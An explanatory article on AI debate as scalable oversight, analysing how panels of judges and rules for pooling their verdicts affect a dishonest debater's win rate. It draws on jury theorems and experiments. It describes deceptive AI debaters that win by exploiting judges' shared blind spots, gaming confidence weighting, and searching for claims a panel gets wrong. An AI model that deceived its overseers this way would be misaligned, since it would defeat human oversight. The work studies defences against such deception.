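# Multiple judges, judge ensembles and aggregated verdicts in AI debate

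## What a debate judge does, and why several might do better than one

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two AI debaters argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is now part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks beyond the supervisors' own ability. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The basic version of debate has a single judge instead of a jury, and whether several judges would do better depends on how judges make mistakes.

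### From question to reward

Irving and colleagues explain the game with a photograph of either a cat or a dog, which both debaters can see and the judge cannot. Suppose it shows a cat. Alice argues for "cat" and Bob for "dog". Both may lie, but each may also reveal one pixel, which is always genuine. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its center. Bob cannot concede that there is an eye there, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel. Alice reveals it, and Bob has no plausible explanation left. The judge, who has followed only the argument, then gives a verdict.

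The hidden picture stands in for the debaters' superior knowledge. Many later experiments use a long story instead, often from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the excerpts they quote.

The verdict then becomes a training signal. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the debate research he pursued with collaborators at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, gives the rule in rough form: if the judge is 75% confident in one answer, its debater gets a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* makes this exact for a model judge. The model gives each answer a raw score, called a logit, and the rewards are

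Alice: logit(cat) − logit(dog)
Bob: logit(dog) − logit(cat)

If a judge puts 75% on "cat" and 25% on "dog", the difference is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, so Alice's argument gets a reward of +1.1 and Bob's gets −1.1. At 50–50, both get zero. Training then makes arguments like Alice's more likely and arguments like Bob's less likely. Both debaters are usually copies of one model, so that model learns from both sides. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so Bob would have been rewarded for lying if he had persuaded the judge.

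Irving and colleagues' central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," should prevent this if it holds. A debater who lies would then give the opponent a winning reply, so two debaters who play as well as possible should both end up telling the truth. They treat the claim as an empirical question to test in each setting. It depends on judges as much as debaters, because a refutation wins only if the judge recognizes it as one.

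The mathematics of the proposal has the same dependence built in. Write H for the judge, a procedure that returns 1 when Alice has won. In a debate of two statements on a question q, Alice can force a win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she has some statement x after which H favors her whatever Bob replies as y. Irving and colleagues prove that with more turns, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. The judge needs to do no more than a quick check at the end. But the proof picks an H whose final check is correct. With a judge who errs on some final statements, a debater who can steer the exchange toward one of them can win with a false answer.

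Human judges make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by one's prior beliefs and not by its logic. They suppose that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but they do not know whether people are above it. In their original proposal for AI debate, they first suggest taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, and then giving better judges more weight.

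### Consultancy and the falsehood win rate

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the opponent matters. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and nobody argues back, though in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) the judge may question the consultant. The consultant has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer, according to *Debate*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), so a judge who believes every consultant is right half the time. Consultancy imitates a bad case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which the rater cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one that sounds good.

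The natural measure of persuasive lies is the falsehood win rate, which is the share of debates in which the judge chooses the false answer. Most studies report accuracy instead. When the judge must choose between one true and one false answer, the two rates add up to 100%. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that model judges were 76% accurate in one experiment, so the false answer won 24% of the time.

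Accuracy and the falsehood win rate no longer add up to 100% once a judge may decline to decide. Bowman wants judges to stay at 50–50 until one side has made a complete case, even if one has argued better. He accepts many unresolved debates as long as the resolved ones come out right. In the human experiments he describes, judges were right on about 84% of questions and confidently wrong on only 6% or 7%; they were hesitant in their other errors. A judge who never decides is useless but has a falsehood win rate of zero, so when judges can abstain, any report of that rate should include the share of undecided debates.

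### Ways to pool verdicts

Suppose three judges, Priya, Tom and Ruth, read the debate about the photograph. Priya says "dog" with 60% confidence, Tom says "dog" with 55%, and Ruth says "cat" with 90%. The correct answer is still "cat", but whether the panel gives it depends on the rule for combining the three verdicts.

| Rule | Applied to the three verdicts | Panel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two votes for "dog", one for "cat" | Dog (false) |
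| Most confident judge | Ruth's 90% is the highest, so her verdict alone counts | Cat (true) |
| Confidence-weighted vote | "Dog" gets 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15, "cat" gets 0.90 | Dog (false) |
| Supermajority with abstention | The bar is three quarters of the votes, and "dog" has two thirds | None |
| Deliberation without forced consensus | The judges exchange reasons and vote again; Ruth's point about the grass wins Tom over | Cat (true), by two to one |
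| Deliberation with forced consensus | The judges talk until all agree | Cat if Priya and Tom yield, dog if Ruth does |

On a question with two answers, a panel of three that weights votes by confidence can never overturn a two-to-one majority, even when the dissenter is as sure as Ruth. Each judge is at least 50% confident in the answer they chose, so the two majority votes together weigh at least 1.00 and the dissenting vote weighs at most 1.00. Averaging the judges' probabilities can overturn the majority. The three judges put 40%, 45% and 90% on "cat", which averages to about 58%, so "cat" wins. This is the same as weighting each vote by how far the judge's confidence is above 50%, so a study that reports a "weighted" vote may have used either calculation. *Verdict* (2025), which presents a software library for building model judges, lists both majority voting and confidence-based averaging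 among the common methods.

Every rule that uses confidence assumes that more confident judges are right more often. Following the most confident judge is the riskiest such rule in a debate, because a lying debater then needs to make only one judge very confident. A supermajority rule blocks a lie that persuades only two judges out of three, but it would also block the truth if only two out of three voted for it.

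When the three judges deliberate, their starting verdicts do not fix the outcome. Tom's change of mind in the table is invented, and Ruth could as easily have given in to the other two. A duty to agree adds pressure on whoever stands alone, right or wrong. Models can deliberate too. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) have model judges reason together and revise their judgments, because they consider a plain majority vote too simple and prone to error. "Debate" in their title means this exchange among the judges, not a contest between two debaters.

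### Individual and shared errors

Suppose Tom voted "dog" because he was skimming and mistook Alice's remark about the grass for Bob's. That is an individual error, which most other judges reading the same transcript would not make, so a large enough panel would outvote him.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) offers an example of a shared error. People who correctly believe that masks protect against COVID-19 may still misjudge the narrower claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. A debater who denies this claim can appeal to the listener's general faith in masks. If nine judges all hold that faith, they may well all be wrong, and their unanimous vote will look like certainty.

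Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes a similar distinction formally. He models a human judge as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers. A procedure can overcome random noise in the judge's answers by repeating a question enough times, but if the judge is systematically wrong about the question, repeating it yields the same wrong answer, and the procedure has to ask different questions. On a panel, one person's fixed belief is still a source of systematic error for that person, but if the other members don't hold it, the error is only an individual one. Whether an error is shared therefore depends on who sits on the panel, which is the main argument for choosing judges who differ from one another.

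Shared errors also make it harder to identify good judges. Irving and colleagues suggest comparing each judge with a stronger signal, such as the majority's verdict. If a lie fools the majority, judges who saw through it will score worse on this test.

Deceptive arguments seem especially likely to work through errors of this sort. Training favors arguments that win repeatedly, and an argument that depends on Tom's skimming will not. In the 2018 paper's small experiment, where debaters revealed pixels of handwritten digits to an image classifier, the classifier's ordinary mistakes were scattered, while the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. This suggests that a skilled liar finds a judge's consistent weaknesses, but the experiment had only one judge, so it couldn't show whether another would have had the same ones.

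There are therefore two things to find out about any panel: whether pooling its verdicts lowers the falsehood win rate, and whether the deceptive arguments that win do so through an error most of the judges share. Voting could lower the falsehood win rate by correcting individual judges' isolated mistakes, yet still let the most effective lies win because they mislead most of the panel.

### The case for pooling, as its supporters put it

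CeSIA's chapter gives the strongest version of this hope and attributes it to Bowman. According to this argument, training could reach an equilibrium in which debaters can convince human judges of many new truths but cannot "reliably" convince them of any falsehood. If a large enough group of people then votes on each argument, the number of false claims accepted can go "down to zero".

The hope that several judges will do better than one rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. As *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) explains, the theorem says that a large panel is almost certain to be right if its members vote independently and do better than chance. A large vote will almost surely reject a false claim that persuades three people in ten, but it will almost surely accept one that persuades six in ten, and adding voters makes that mistake more likely.

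CeSIA dates the claim about votes to 2024. Bowman did not mention votes in his December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, or in its slides. He hoped to train judges well, and envisaged "a very small, very heavily trained group" of them, whereas the claim about votes requires a large group. When an audience member suggested that a debater's best strategy might be to hide its fallacies in the judges' blind spots, Bowman agreed that the worry was real. He expected careful judges to learn to avoid a fallacy after losing to it a few times, but said that if human reasoning has deep vulnerabilities that no training removes, "then none of this works." If Bowman did make the claim about votes in 2024, it shifted the emphasis of the case from the quality of judges to their number.

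The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, treats the matter as open. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by its researchers Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased and context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the institute asks how to get good outputs from a model trained on ratings from people with less expertise than the model, despite those raters' limits. Three of the agenda's questions concern pooling. The first is whether it helps to weight ratings by confidence, either by discounting a rater's less confident choices or by discounting raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The second is whether pooling several people's ratings improves alignment through the "wisdom of the crowds", and the third is whether raters should discuss their preferences before they rate.

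All three questions appear under the heading "Systematic human error", but only some of the causes the agenda lists are likely to be shared by a whole group of raters. Idiosyncratic priors and lapses of attention differ from rater to rater, so pooling judgments has a fair chance of reducing these errors. Cognitive biases and moral blind spots may be common to the whole group. In that case, it isn't obvious that adding raters or weighting by confidence would help, since people can be very sure of what everyone around them believes. Discussion might help if one rater sees the flaw and can explain it. According to the agenda, discussion can have outsize effects on a group's accuracy. It could also make the group less accurate if a confident rater talks the others into a mistake.

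## What probability theory says a vote can and cannot repair

The hope for large panels rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In its original form, the theorem assumes that every judge has the same probability p of choosing the true answer, that p is above one half, and that judges make mistakes independently of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares such votes to tosses of a coin biased toward the truth.

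For a panel of k judges, with k odd to avoid ties, *When the crowd gets it wrong*, a paper on collective wisdom in machine learning, gives the probability as a sum over every possible majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), for all j greater than k/2

Here j is the number of judges who are right, and C(k, j) counts the ways of choosing j judges out of k. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The panel is therefore right 78.4% of the time. A panel of seven such judges is right 87.4% of the time, and a panel of thirteen is right 93.8% of the time.

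If each judge is right only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives a panel of seven an accuracy of 12.6%. Going from one judge to seven therefore raises a lie's win rate from 70% to 87.4%.

Judges of unequal ability cause a milder problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, very large panels still approach certainty if their members are competent on average, but adding weaker judges to a small panel can make it worse. If a judge who is right 90% of the time is joined by two who are right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right only 79.2% of the time.

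Independence is much harder to get. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the encyclopedia points out that the votes still have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room. In AI debate, the judges all read the same transcript, and each debater wrote their part of it to persuade the judges.

### Counting effective votes

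Researchers often summarize this dependence in a single number, the average error correlation r between pairs of judges. Suppose each judge errs at a rate e. The share of wrong votes on a panel of k judges will vary from debate to debate, and *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of the vote as

e(1 − e) × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

If the judges are independent, r is 0 and the variance is e(1 − e)/k, which shrinks steadily as the panel grows. To find how many independent judges would give the same variance as a correlated panel, set the expression above equal to e(1 − e)/n and solve for n:

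n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the effective number of votes. With an error correlation of 0.2, seven judges count as 3.2 votes and thirty count as 4.4. For large panels the denominator is close to kr, so n approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is five votes at a correlation of 0.2 and two at 0.5. This is how the nine model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* can provide only about as much information as two independent judges.

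The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* therefore checks it against an estimate that doesn't need this assumption, k divided by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of pairwise correlations. Some patterns of dependence don't show up in pairwise correlations.

A more serious limitation is that the effective number measures only how much of the judges' random scatter averages out. This number, n, is at least one unless r is negative, but a panel can still do worse than one of its typical members, because averaging also makes the panel more reliably wrong on any debate where most of its judges lean toward the wrong side.

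### Debates that mislead most judges

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) trace the problem to shared evidence. Condorcet's jurors might each have a separate clue to the truth, so every new juror adds one. In a courtroom, the jurors all see the same evidence, and enlarging the jury doesn't add to it. Suppose the wind blew an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the jurors think it could only have got there with its owner. If ten of them vote to convict, the eleventh probably will too.

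Dietrich and List treat the votes as independent only once the evidence is fixed. They prove that as the jury grows, its majority almost surely matches the verdict of an ideal reader of that evidence. The majority's chance of being right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Voting can correct individual jurors' misreadings of the evidence, but it can't correct for misleading evidence.

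A panel of debate judges is in a similar position, with two differences. First, Dietrich and List assume that, whatever the evidence, each juror is more likely than not to agree with the ideal reader. A widespread prejudice can make that false, so most judges may decide wrongly even when the transcript contains everything they need. Second, the evidence in a trial is given before the jurors interpret it, whereas debaters choose what to show the judges, and a dishonest debater will look for misleading material.

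A slightly more general model covers both kinds of failure by giving each debate its own number s, the share of possible judges who would choose the true answer after reading it. A panel is drawn at random from all possible judges, so Condorcet's sum applies to each debate separately, with s in place of p. In every debate, a majority vote is therefore more likely than a single judge to give the verdict that most possible judges would give, whether or not it is right.

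The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the theorem's two conditions, and this tension applies to debate judges. Across all debates, judges may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated. Within a single debate, their remaining errors may be independent, but there is no guarantee that most of the judges are right. It is rarely reasonable to assume both conditions, whether across all debates or within a single one.

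Suppose that 20% of debates are misleading, and that each judge is right with probability 0.3 on those and 0.8 on the rest. A single judge is then right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of the time, as in the first example. The table compares these two cases with a third in which half of all debates are misleading.

| Judges on the panel | Independent errors, each judge 70% accurate | One debate in five misleading | Half of debates misleading |
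|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% | 55.6% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.9% | 54.6% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 80.7% | 52.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 50% |

When one debate in five is misleading, a panel of seven judges is right 79.9% of the time, and very large panels settle at 80%, the share of debates that are not misleading. Accuracy improves overall because the panel of seven cuts falsehood's win rate from 20% to 3.3% on ordinary debates, but the panel also raises that rate from 70% to 87.4% on misleading ones.

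If debaters can make half of all debates misleading, seven judges do slightly worse (54.6%) than one (55%). In this example, a panel of seven breaks even with a single judge when about 49% of debates are misleading. A panel that beat a single judge before training could therefore lose its advantage if training teaches debaters to produce more misleading debates.

This is hard to see from the effective number of votes. In the case with one misleading debate in five, the error correlation is only 0.19, so the effective number of votes can't exceed 5.25. Five independent judges who are each 70% accurate would reach 83.7% accuracy, but here no panel of any size exceeds 80.7%. When half the debates are misleading, seven judges count as 2.8 effective votes under the formula, although they do slightly worse than one judge.

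### Why a smaller panel can beat a larger one

When one debate in five is misleading, the accuracy in the table peaks at thirteen judges and then falls gradually to 80%. A panel of thirteen is already right on 99.3% of ordinary debates, so adding judges corrects few further errors there. On misleading debates, the same panel still happens to be right 6.2% of the time, and that share shrinks as the panel grows.

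According to the encyclopedia, this decline cannot happen if debates on which the share of judges who would be right is a given distance above one half are at least as common as debates on which it is the same distance below. For instance, there must be at least as many debates on which 70% of judges would be right as debates on which 30% would be. Accuracy then rises with panel size, though usually to a limit below 100%. The example fails this condition because its ordinary debates are all at 80%, so there are none at 70% to balance the ones at 30%.

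Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, found the same effect in models of animal groups. In one model, the animals smell an odor in the water and vote on which of two patches contains food. Currents make the odor more or less reliable for the whole group at once. If the odor's base reliability is 0.55, the current raises or lowers it by 0.25, and the current is favorable 80% of the time, the numbers match the example above, in which one debate in five is misleading.

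Their other model is closer to judges who share a rule of thumb. Each member of the group relies either on a cue of its own or on a common cue. Suppose 60% of debate judges check the quotations for themselves and are right 70% of the time. The other 40% trust whichever debater sounds more expert, a rule that favors the truth in 60% of debates. When that rule is wrong, only the independent judges who are right vote for the truth, and they make up 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of judges. Since that is less than half, a very large panel is right only when the common cue is right, which is 60% of the time. One judge alone would be right 66% of the time, and a panel of seven 71.8%, the best result for any panel size. A minority that follows a shared cue can thus decide a large panel's verdict, even though most judges check for themselves.

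Kao and Couzin find that large groups approach perfect accuracy in only about a third of the settings of either model, and in 7.6% when they combine the two. These shares count every combination of parameters as equally likely, so they aren't estimates of how often real panels fall short of it. *Majority rules*, a review of research on how people use majority opinion, argues that the result doesn't contradict Condorcet because it probably comes from dependence between the votes. That reading is fair, but it doesn't help someone choose the size of a panel whose judges all read the same transcript.

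The advantage of small groups is also limited. They do better because chance occasionally gives them a correct majority that a large group would never have. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* suggests that large groups might get some of this benefit by splitting into subgroups, which lowers their effective size. A debate panel designed this way would involve paying for many judges and deliberately wasting some of their votes.

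### Demanding more than a majority

A panel may also decline to decide unless the vote is lopsided. In the case with one misleading debate in five, if an answer needs six of the seven votes, the false answer wins 6.6% of all debates, down from 20.1% under simple majority. But 47% of debates stay undecided, and the true answer wins only 46%. Of the debates that the panel does decide, 12.5% go to the false answer, and nearly all of those are misleading debates.

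The rule works here because the misleading arguments are less persuasive than the honest ones. In a misleading debate 70% of judges choose the false answer, while in an ordinary debate 80% choose the true one, so a high threshold blocks a larger share of false verdicts than of true ones. A very large panel with a 75% threshold would decide every ordinary debate correctly and leave every misleading one undecided.

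A supermajority rule is a good defense against moderately persuasive lies, but the benefit disappears as the lies become more persuasive. If a misleading debate persuades 80% of judges, the six-vote rule still leaves about 20% of decided debates wrong. If it persuades 90%, the rule leaves 27% wrong, compared with 22.6% under simple majority, because the higher threshold now screens out honest victories more often than dishonest ones.

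Even a unanimous vote may be weak evidence. Dietrich and List consider jurors who follow misleading evidence as readily as good evidence. If the evidence misleads one time in five and both verdicts were equally likely at the start, a unanimous vote by an enormous jury justifies only 80% confidence, so no jury, however large, could meet a 95% standard for conviction.

*When consensus acquits* defends a rule that frees a defendant when every judge votes to convict. It traces the rule to the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea. More votes on one side are stronger evidence only if the judges' information is independent. If the same influence might have swayed every judge, unanimity can be a warning sign.

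Here is an example of how this could happen in debate. Suppose seven judges are independent and 70% accurate, except that in one debate out of twenty the liar finds an argument that persuades every judge. A six-to-one verdict is then wrong 1.4% of the time, but a unanimous verdict is wrong 39% of the time. Real lies will seldom persuade every judge, but a lie that persuades most of them has the same effect to a lesser degree.

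*The wisdom of stalemates* offers some support for requiring more than a simple majority. In its simulations, groups whose members exchange opinions until they agree are substantially more accurate than groups that take a simple majority of first votes, especially when some members rely on a common cue. Requiring consensus filters out some decisions that a simple majority would have got wrong. However, the simulated members change their minds according to simple rules, and none of them tries to deceive the group.

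### Weighting votes by confidence

A bare vote ignores how confident each judge is. If judges err independently and their stated confidences are accurate, Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine them, which is to start from even odds and multiply by the odds each judge gives. Ruth, who was 90% sure of "cat" in the earlier example, gives odds of 9 to 1 for it. Priya's 60% and Tom's 55% for "dog" are odds of 1.5 to 1 and about 1.2 to 1 against "cat". The combined odds are about 4.9 to 1 for "cat", or 83%, so Ruth's verdict should outweigh the other two.

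The result depends on calibrated confidences, meaning that judges who say they are 90% sure are right about 90% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* found that debate improved human judges' calibration as well as their accuracy, which is encouraging for weighted votes.

But calibration is an average over many debates. Judges who are wrong in 10% of their 90%-confident verdicts could be perfectly calibrated even if all those errors fell on the same few debates. On those debates, the weighted vote would give the wrong verdict with very high confidence.

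In the misleading debates described earlier, 70% of judges choose the false answer, so it wins a simple majority vote of seven judges 87.4% of the time. If votes are weighted in proportion to confidence, and the judges who choose correctly are 90% confident while the rest are 60% confident, the false answer wins 64.7% of the time. If the confidences are swapped, it wins 97.1% of the time. Multiplying the judges' odds gives confident judges more influence and makes both effects larger, so the false answer wins 32.9% of the time in the first case and 99.6% in the second.

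Whether weighting votes by confidence helps therefore depends on how a lie works. If it works by confusing people, the judges who fall for it should be unsure, and weighting would favor the few who understood the argument. If it appeals to something most judges already believe, like the general faith in masks in the earlier example, those judges may be surer than the dissenters. A debater who knows about the weighting has a reason to prefer the second kind of lie.

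Some other failures are easier to repair with a better pooling rule. *RoPoLL* studies juries of model judges in which some members are corrupted, for instance because they flatter the writer or refuse to answer. When a panel averages its members' scores, a single corrupted judge can shift the result without limit. The paper's alternative, a robust estimate of the mean, tolerates corruption of up to half the jury. Beyond that point, a rule that uses only the votes cannot distinguish a majority that shares an error from a majority that is right.

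### Judge hacking and the worst case

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. In a recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into smaller claims until one remains that the judge can check. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the paper shows that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win, calls for solutions to this "judge hacking", and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse panels may reduce the risk. It also predicts that a panel whose members share a bias will keep making the same error however many judges it has, which matches the behavior of misleading debates in the model above.

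According to Carro and colleagues, the paper leaves four questions open. One concerns calibration, because the value of confidence weighting depends on it. Another is how much diversity helps, and in what form. Diversity helps if it makes judges wrong on different debates, and differences in skill alone don't provide that advantage.

The effect of deliberation is also an open question. Theory alone doesn't settle it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, talking gives each judge access to the others' information and ways of thinking but also makes the judges more alike. A diverse group has more to gain from talking than one whose members already know and think similar things. Hybrid panels of people and models would help if lies that fool people usually fail on models and vice versa, but whether they do has to be measured.

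Voudouris, Witte and Akata also distinguish average-case from worst-case robustness and consider the worst case crucial. A panel is robust on average if it does well across a typical sample of debates. To be robust in the worst case, it must also withstand the most damaging claim a debater could steer the debate to.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) had already defined both standards formally. It assigns each outcome a distance from the truth, such as 0 for the true answer and 1 for the false one. A debate design meets the average standard if the expected distance is at most some small ε when both debaters play as well as possible. With distances of 0 and 1, the expected distance is the falsehood win rate. The worst-case standard requires the distance to be at most ε in every possible state of the world and after every exchange that best play allows,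 so a design fails if the false answer can win in even one state.

The gap between the two standards can be very large. Suppose a dishonest debater can choose among 100 final claims, and each has an independent 1% chance of being one that most judges would get wrong. A large panel would be right about 99% of the time on claims picked at random. But the chance that at least one of the 100 claims would mislead it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and a skilled debater will look for that claim. An honest opponent may be able to keep the debater from reaching it, so the lie would not necessarily win 63% of the time. Still, accuracy on ordinary debates is weak evidence of accuracy when a debater is searching for claims the panel would get wrong.

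Diversity can improve the worst case even when it does little for the average. Suppose two groups of judges each hold a false belief that the other lacks. When a lie exploits one group's belief, judges in that group are right 10% of the time and judges in the other group are right 80% of the time. Against seven judges from one group, the liar picks the matching lie and wins 99.7% of the time. Against four judges from one group and three from the other, the liar does best by targeting the four, and wins 80.3% of the time. The liar still wins most debates against the mixed panel, and a lie that exploits a belief both groups hold would work as well against it as against a uniform panel.

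## Experiments that pool human verdicts on AI debates

Pooling human verdicts sharply reduced errors in the first experiment that tested it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people judge debates about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Single judges chose the false answer in 12% of debates. When the researchers combined several judges' verdicts on the same question and weighted them by confidence, that rate fell to between 2% and 5%. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a much weaker result from debates about science and technology, where the best panels still chose the false answer 35% of the time. The two experiments differ in several ways, only some of which involve voting.

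### Pooling verdicts on a hidden story

Both debaters in the first experiment were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For every turn, the model wrote sixteen versions of its argument, and another copy picked the most persuasive one. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool checked each quotation against the text, so judges knew which quotations were genuine. The experiment used 47 hard questions, each with the right answer and the most tempting wrong answer.

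Khan and colleagues chose the 21 judges from a group of 30, keeping those who agreed most with one another and explained their choices best. A judge saw each question only once, as either a debate or a consultancy, with or without the chance to ask questions along the way. The judges gave 953 verdicts, four to eight per question in each of these four formats. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Single judges were right 78% of the time with a consultant and 88% with a debate.

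The researchers then pooled the verdicts after the fact, using four rules: follow the most confident judge, take a majority vote, weight votes by confidence, or weight them by the square of confidence, which gives very confident judges even more influence. For each panel size, they averaged the results over every panel they could form from the verdicts on a question. All four rules raised accuracy in all formats, by up to ten percentage points. The two confidence-weighted rules did best and brought debate accuracy to 95–98%, with the highest figure from panels of six. A ten-point gain would raise consultancy accuracy to about 88%, the same as a single judge's accuracy in debate.

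These gains are close to what Condorcet's formula predicts for independent judges. If each judge is right 88% of the time, a majority of three is right 96.0% of the time and a majority of five 98.6%. But with only 47 questions, the difference between 95% and 98% is one or two questions. A panel that got 46 of 47 right could plausibly have a true accuracy as low as 89%. The results for the largest panels also include some smaller panels, because when a question had too few verdicts to fill a panel, the researchers used however many there were.

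Part of the advantage of confidence weighting is probably better tie-breaking. Judges had to put between 55% and 95% on the answer they chose, so on a panel of three, as in the earlier example, simple confidence weighting gives the same verdict as a majority vote. On a panel of four or six, a majority vote can tie, and the researchers then picked an answer at random. Confidence weighting usually settles such ties in favor of the surer side. Surer judges were right more often, and in debates without judge questions, verdicts with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. Keeping only those verdicts would have meant discarding about a third of the total, while pooling reached similar accuracy and still answered every question.

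The gain for consultancy is harder to interpret. The researchers chose the consultant's side at random for each judge, so a panel on one question could include some judges who had heard the case for the right answer and others who had heard the case for the wrong one. The panel's vote could then reflect both sides, somewhat as in a debate, even though no judge had heard both. In practice, an AI that lies to one judge would probably tell the others the same lie, and the panel would lose this protection.

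### More judges or more debates

Khan and colleagues were unsure where the gain came from. Pooling might cancel out mistakes by the judges or by the honest debater. The second explanation makes sense only if the verdicts on a question came from more than one debate. They certainly did when judges could ask questions, because each judge's questions led to a different exchange. A panel's verdict then combined several judges and several attempts to argue for the truth.

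Two invented cases show why it matters whether judges read the same debate. In the first, every debate contains the information judges need, but each judge independently errs 12% of the time. In the second, judges make no mistakes of their own, but in 12% of debates the honest debater leaves out the decisive quotation, and every judge who reads the transcript gets the answer wrong. A single judge is right 88% of the time in both cases. If five judges each read a separate debate on the question, their majority is wrong only 1.4% of the time in both cases. If all five read the same debate, the error rate is still 1.4% in the first case but stays at 12% in the second.

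If the second case is closer to the truth, the experiment mainly supports running the debate again. That would still be useful, since giving each panel member a separate AI debate would add little expense compared with the value of people's time. But it would protect only against mistakes that the honest debater doesn't make every time. If the true answer is hard to defend, or the dishonest debater has an argument that works in every debate, new transcripts will have the same problem.

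### Mistakes a second judge would repeat

Two error analyses offer some evidence on which case is more realistic. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories for all 161 wrong verdicts in their experiment, and labeled each verdict with every cause they found. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had done the same in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* for an earlier experiment with similar stories but human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges in that experiment were right in 84% of 154 debates, against 74% of consultancies, so about two dozen debate verdicts were wrong.

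The table gives the share of wrong debate verdicts with each label. The last column is a judgment about what would happen if someone else read the same transcript, since neither team tested this.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | AI debaters | Human debaters | Would a second judge repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used evidence poorly | 67% | 46% | Often, because the evidence is missing for everyone |
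| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 26% | 21% | Often |
| True answer hard to show with quotations | 26% | Not a category | Often, and a new debate might not help |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 25% | 38% | Seldom |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 5% | 29% | Only if the second judge shares it |
| Judge ended the debate after one round | Not possible | 25% | Often, because the transcript lacks the rebuttals |
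| Question itself was faulty | Not a category | 13% | Nearly always |

Most wrong verdicts on AI debates involved weak play by the honest debater, who usually failed to quote a passage from the story that would have proved the true answer or refuted the liar. Everyone who read that transcript would have been at the same disadvantage. A weak case can still persuade some people, so they wouldn't all have been wrong, but the share of judges who favored the truth was probably lower than usual. The second invented case therefore seems to describe part of what happened, and some of the improvement from 88% to 98% might disappear if the whole panel read the same transcript.

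Having several judges vote on a single transcript could still correct many errors. Inattention played a part in a quarter of the errors with AI debaters and in more than a third with human ones, and a few judges in the first experiment clicked on the wrong answer by mistake. Many errors had several causes, so adding up the labels wouldn't give the share of errors that voting would remove. Judges also differ in skill. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates combined, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. With differences that large, choosing judges well might improve accuracy as much as adding more of them.

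False intuitions are the closest category in either analysis to judge hacking. They contributed to 29% of errors with human debaters (about seven verdicts) and 5% with GPT-4-Turbo (about three). The comparison is rough because the two teams defined the category slightly differently. Still, skilled human debaters are plausibly better than a 2023 model at finding out what a judge is inclined to believe. If so, with stronger AI debaters, a larger share of errors would come from false intuitions, which a panel corrects only when its members have different intuitions.

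### Judges who start with the wrong belief

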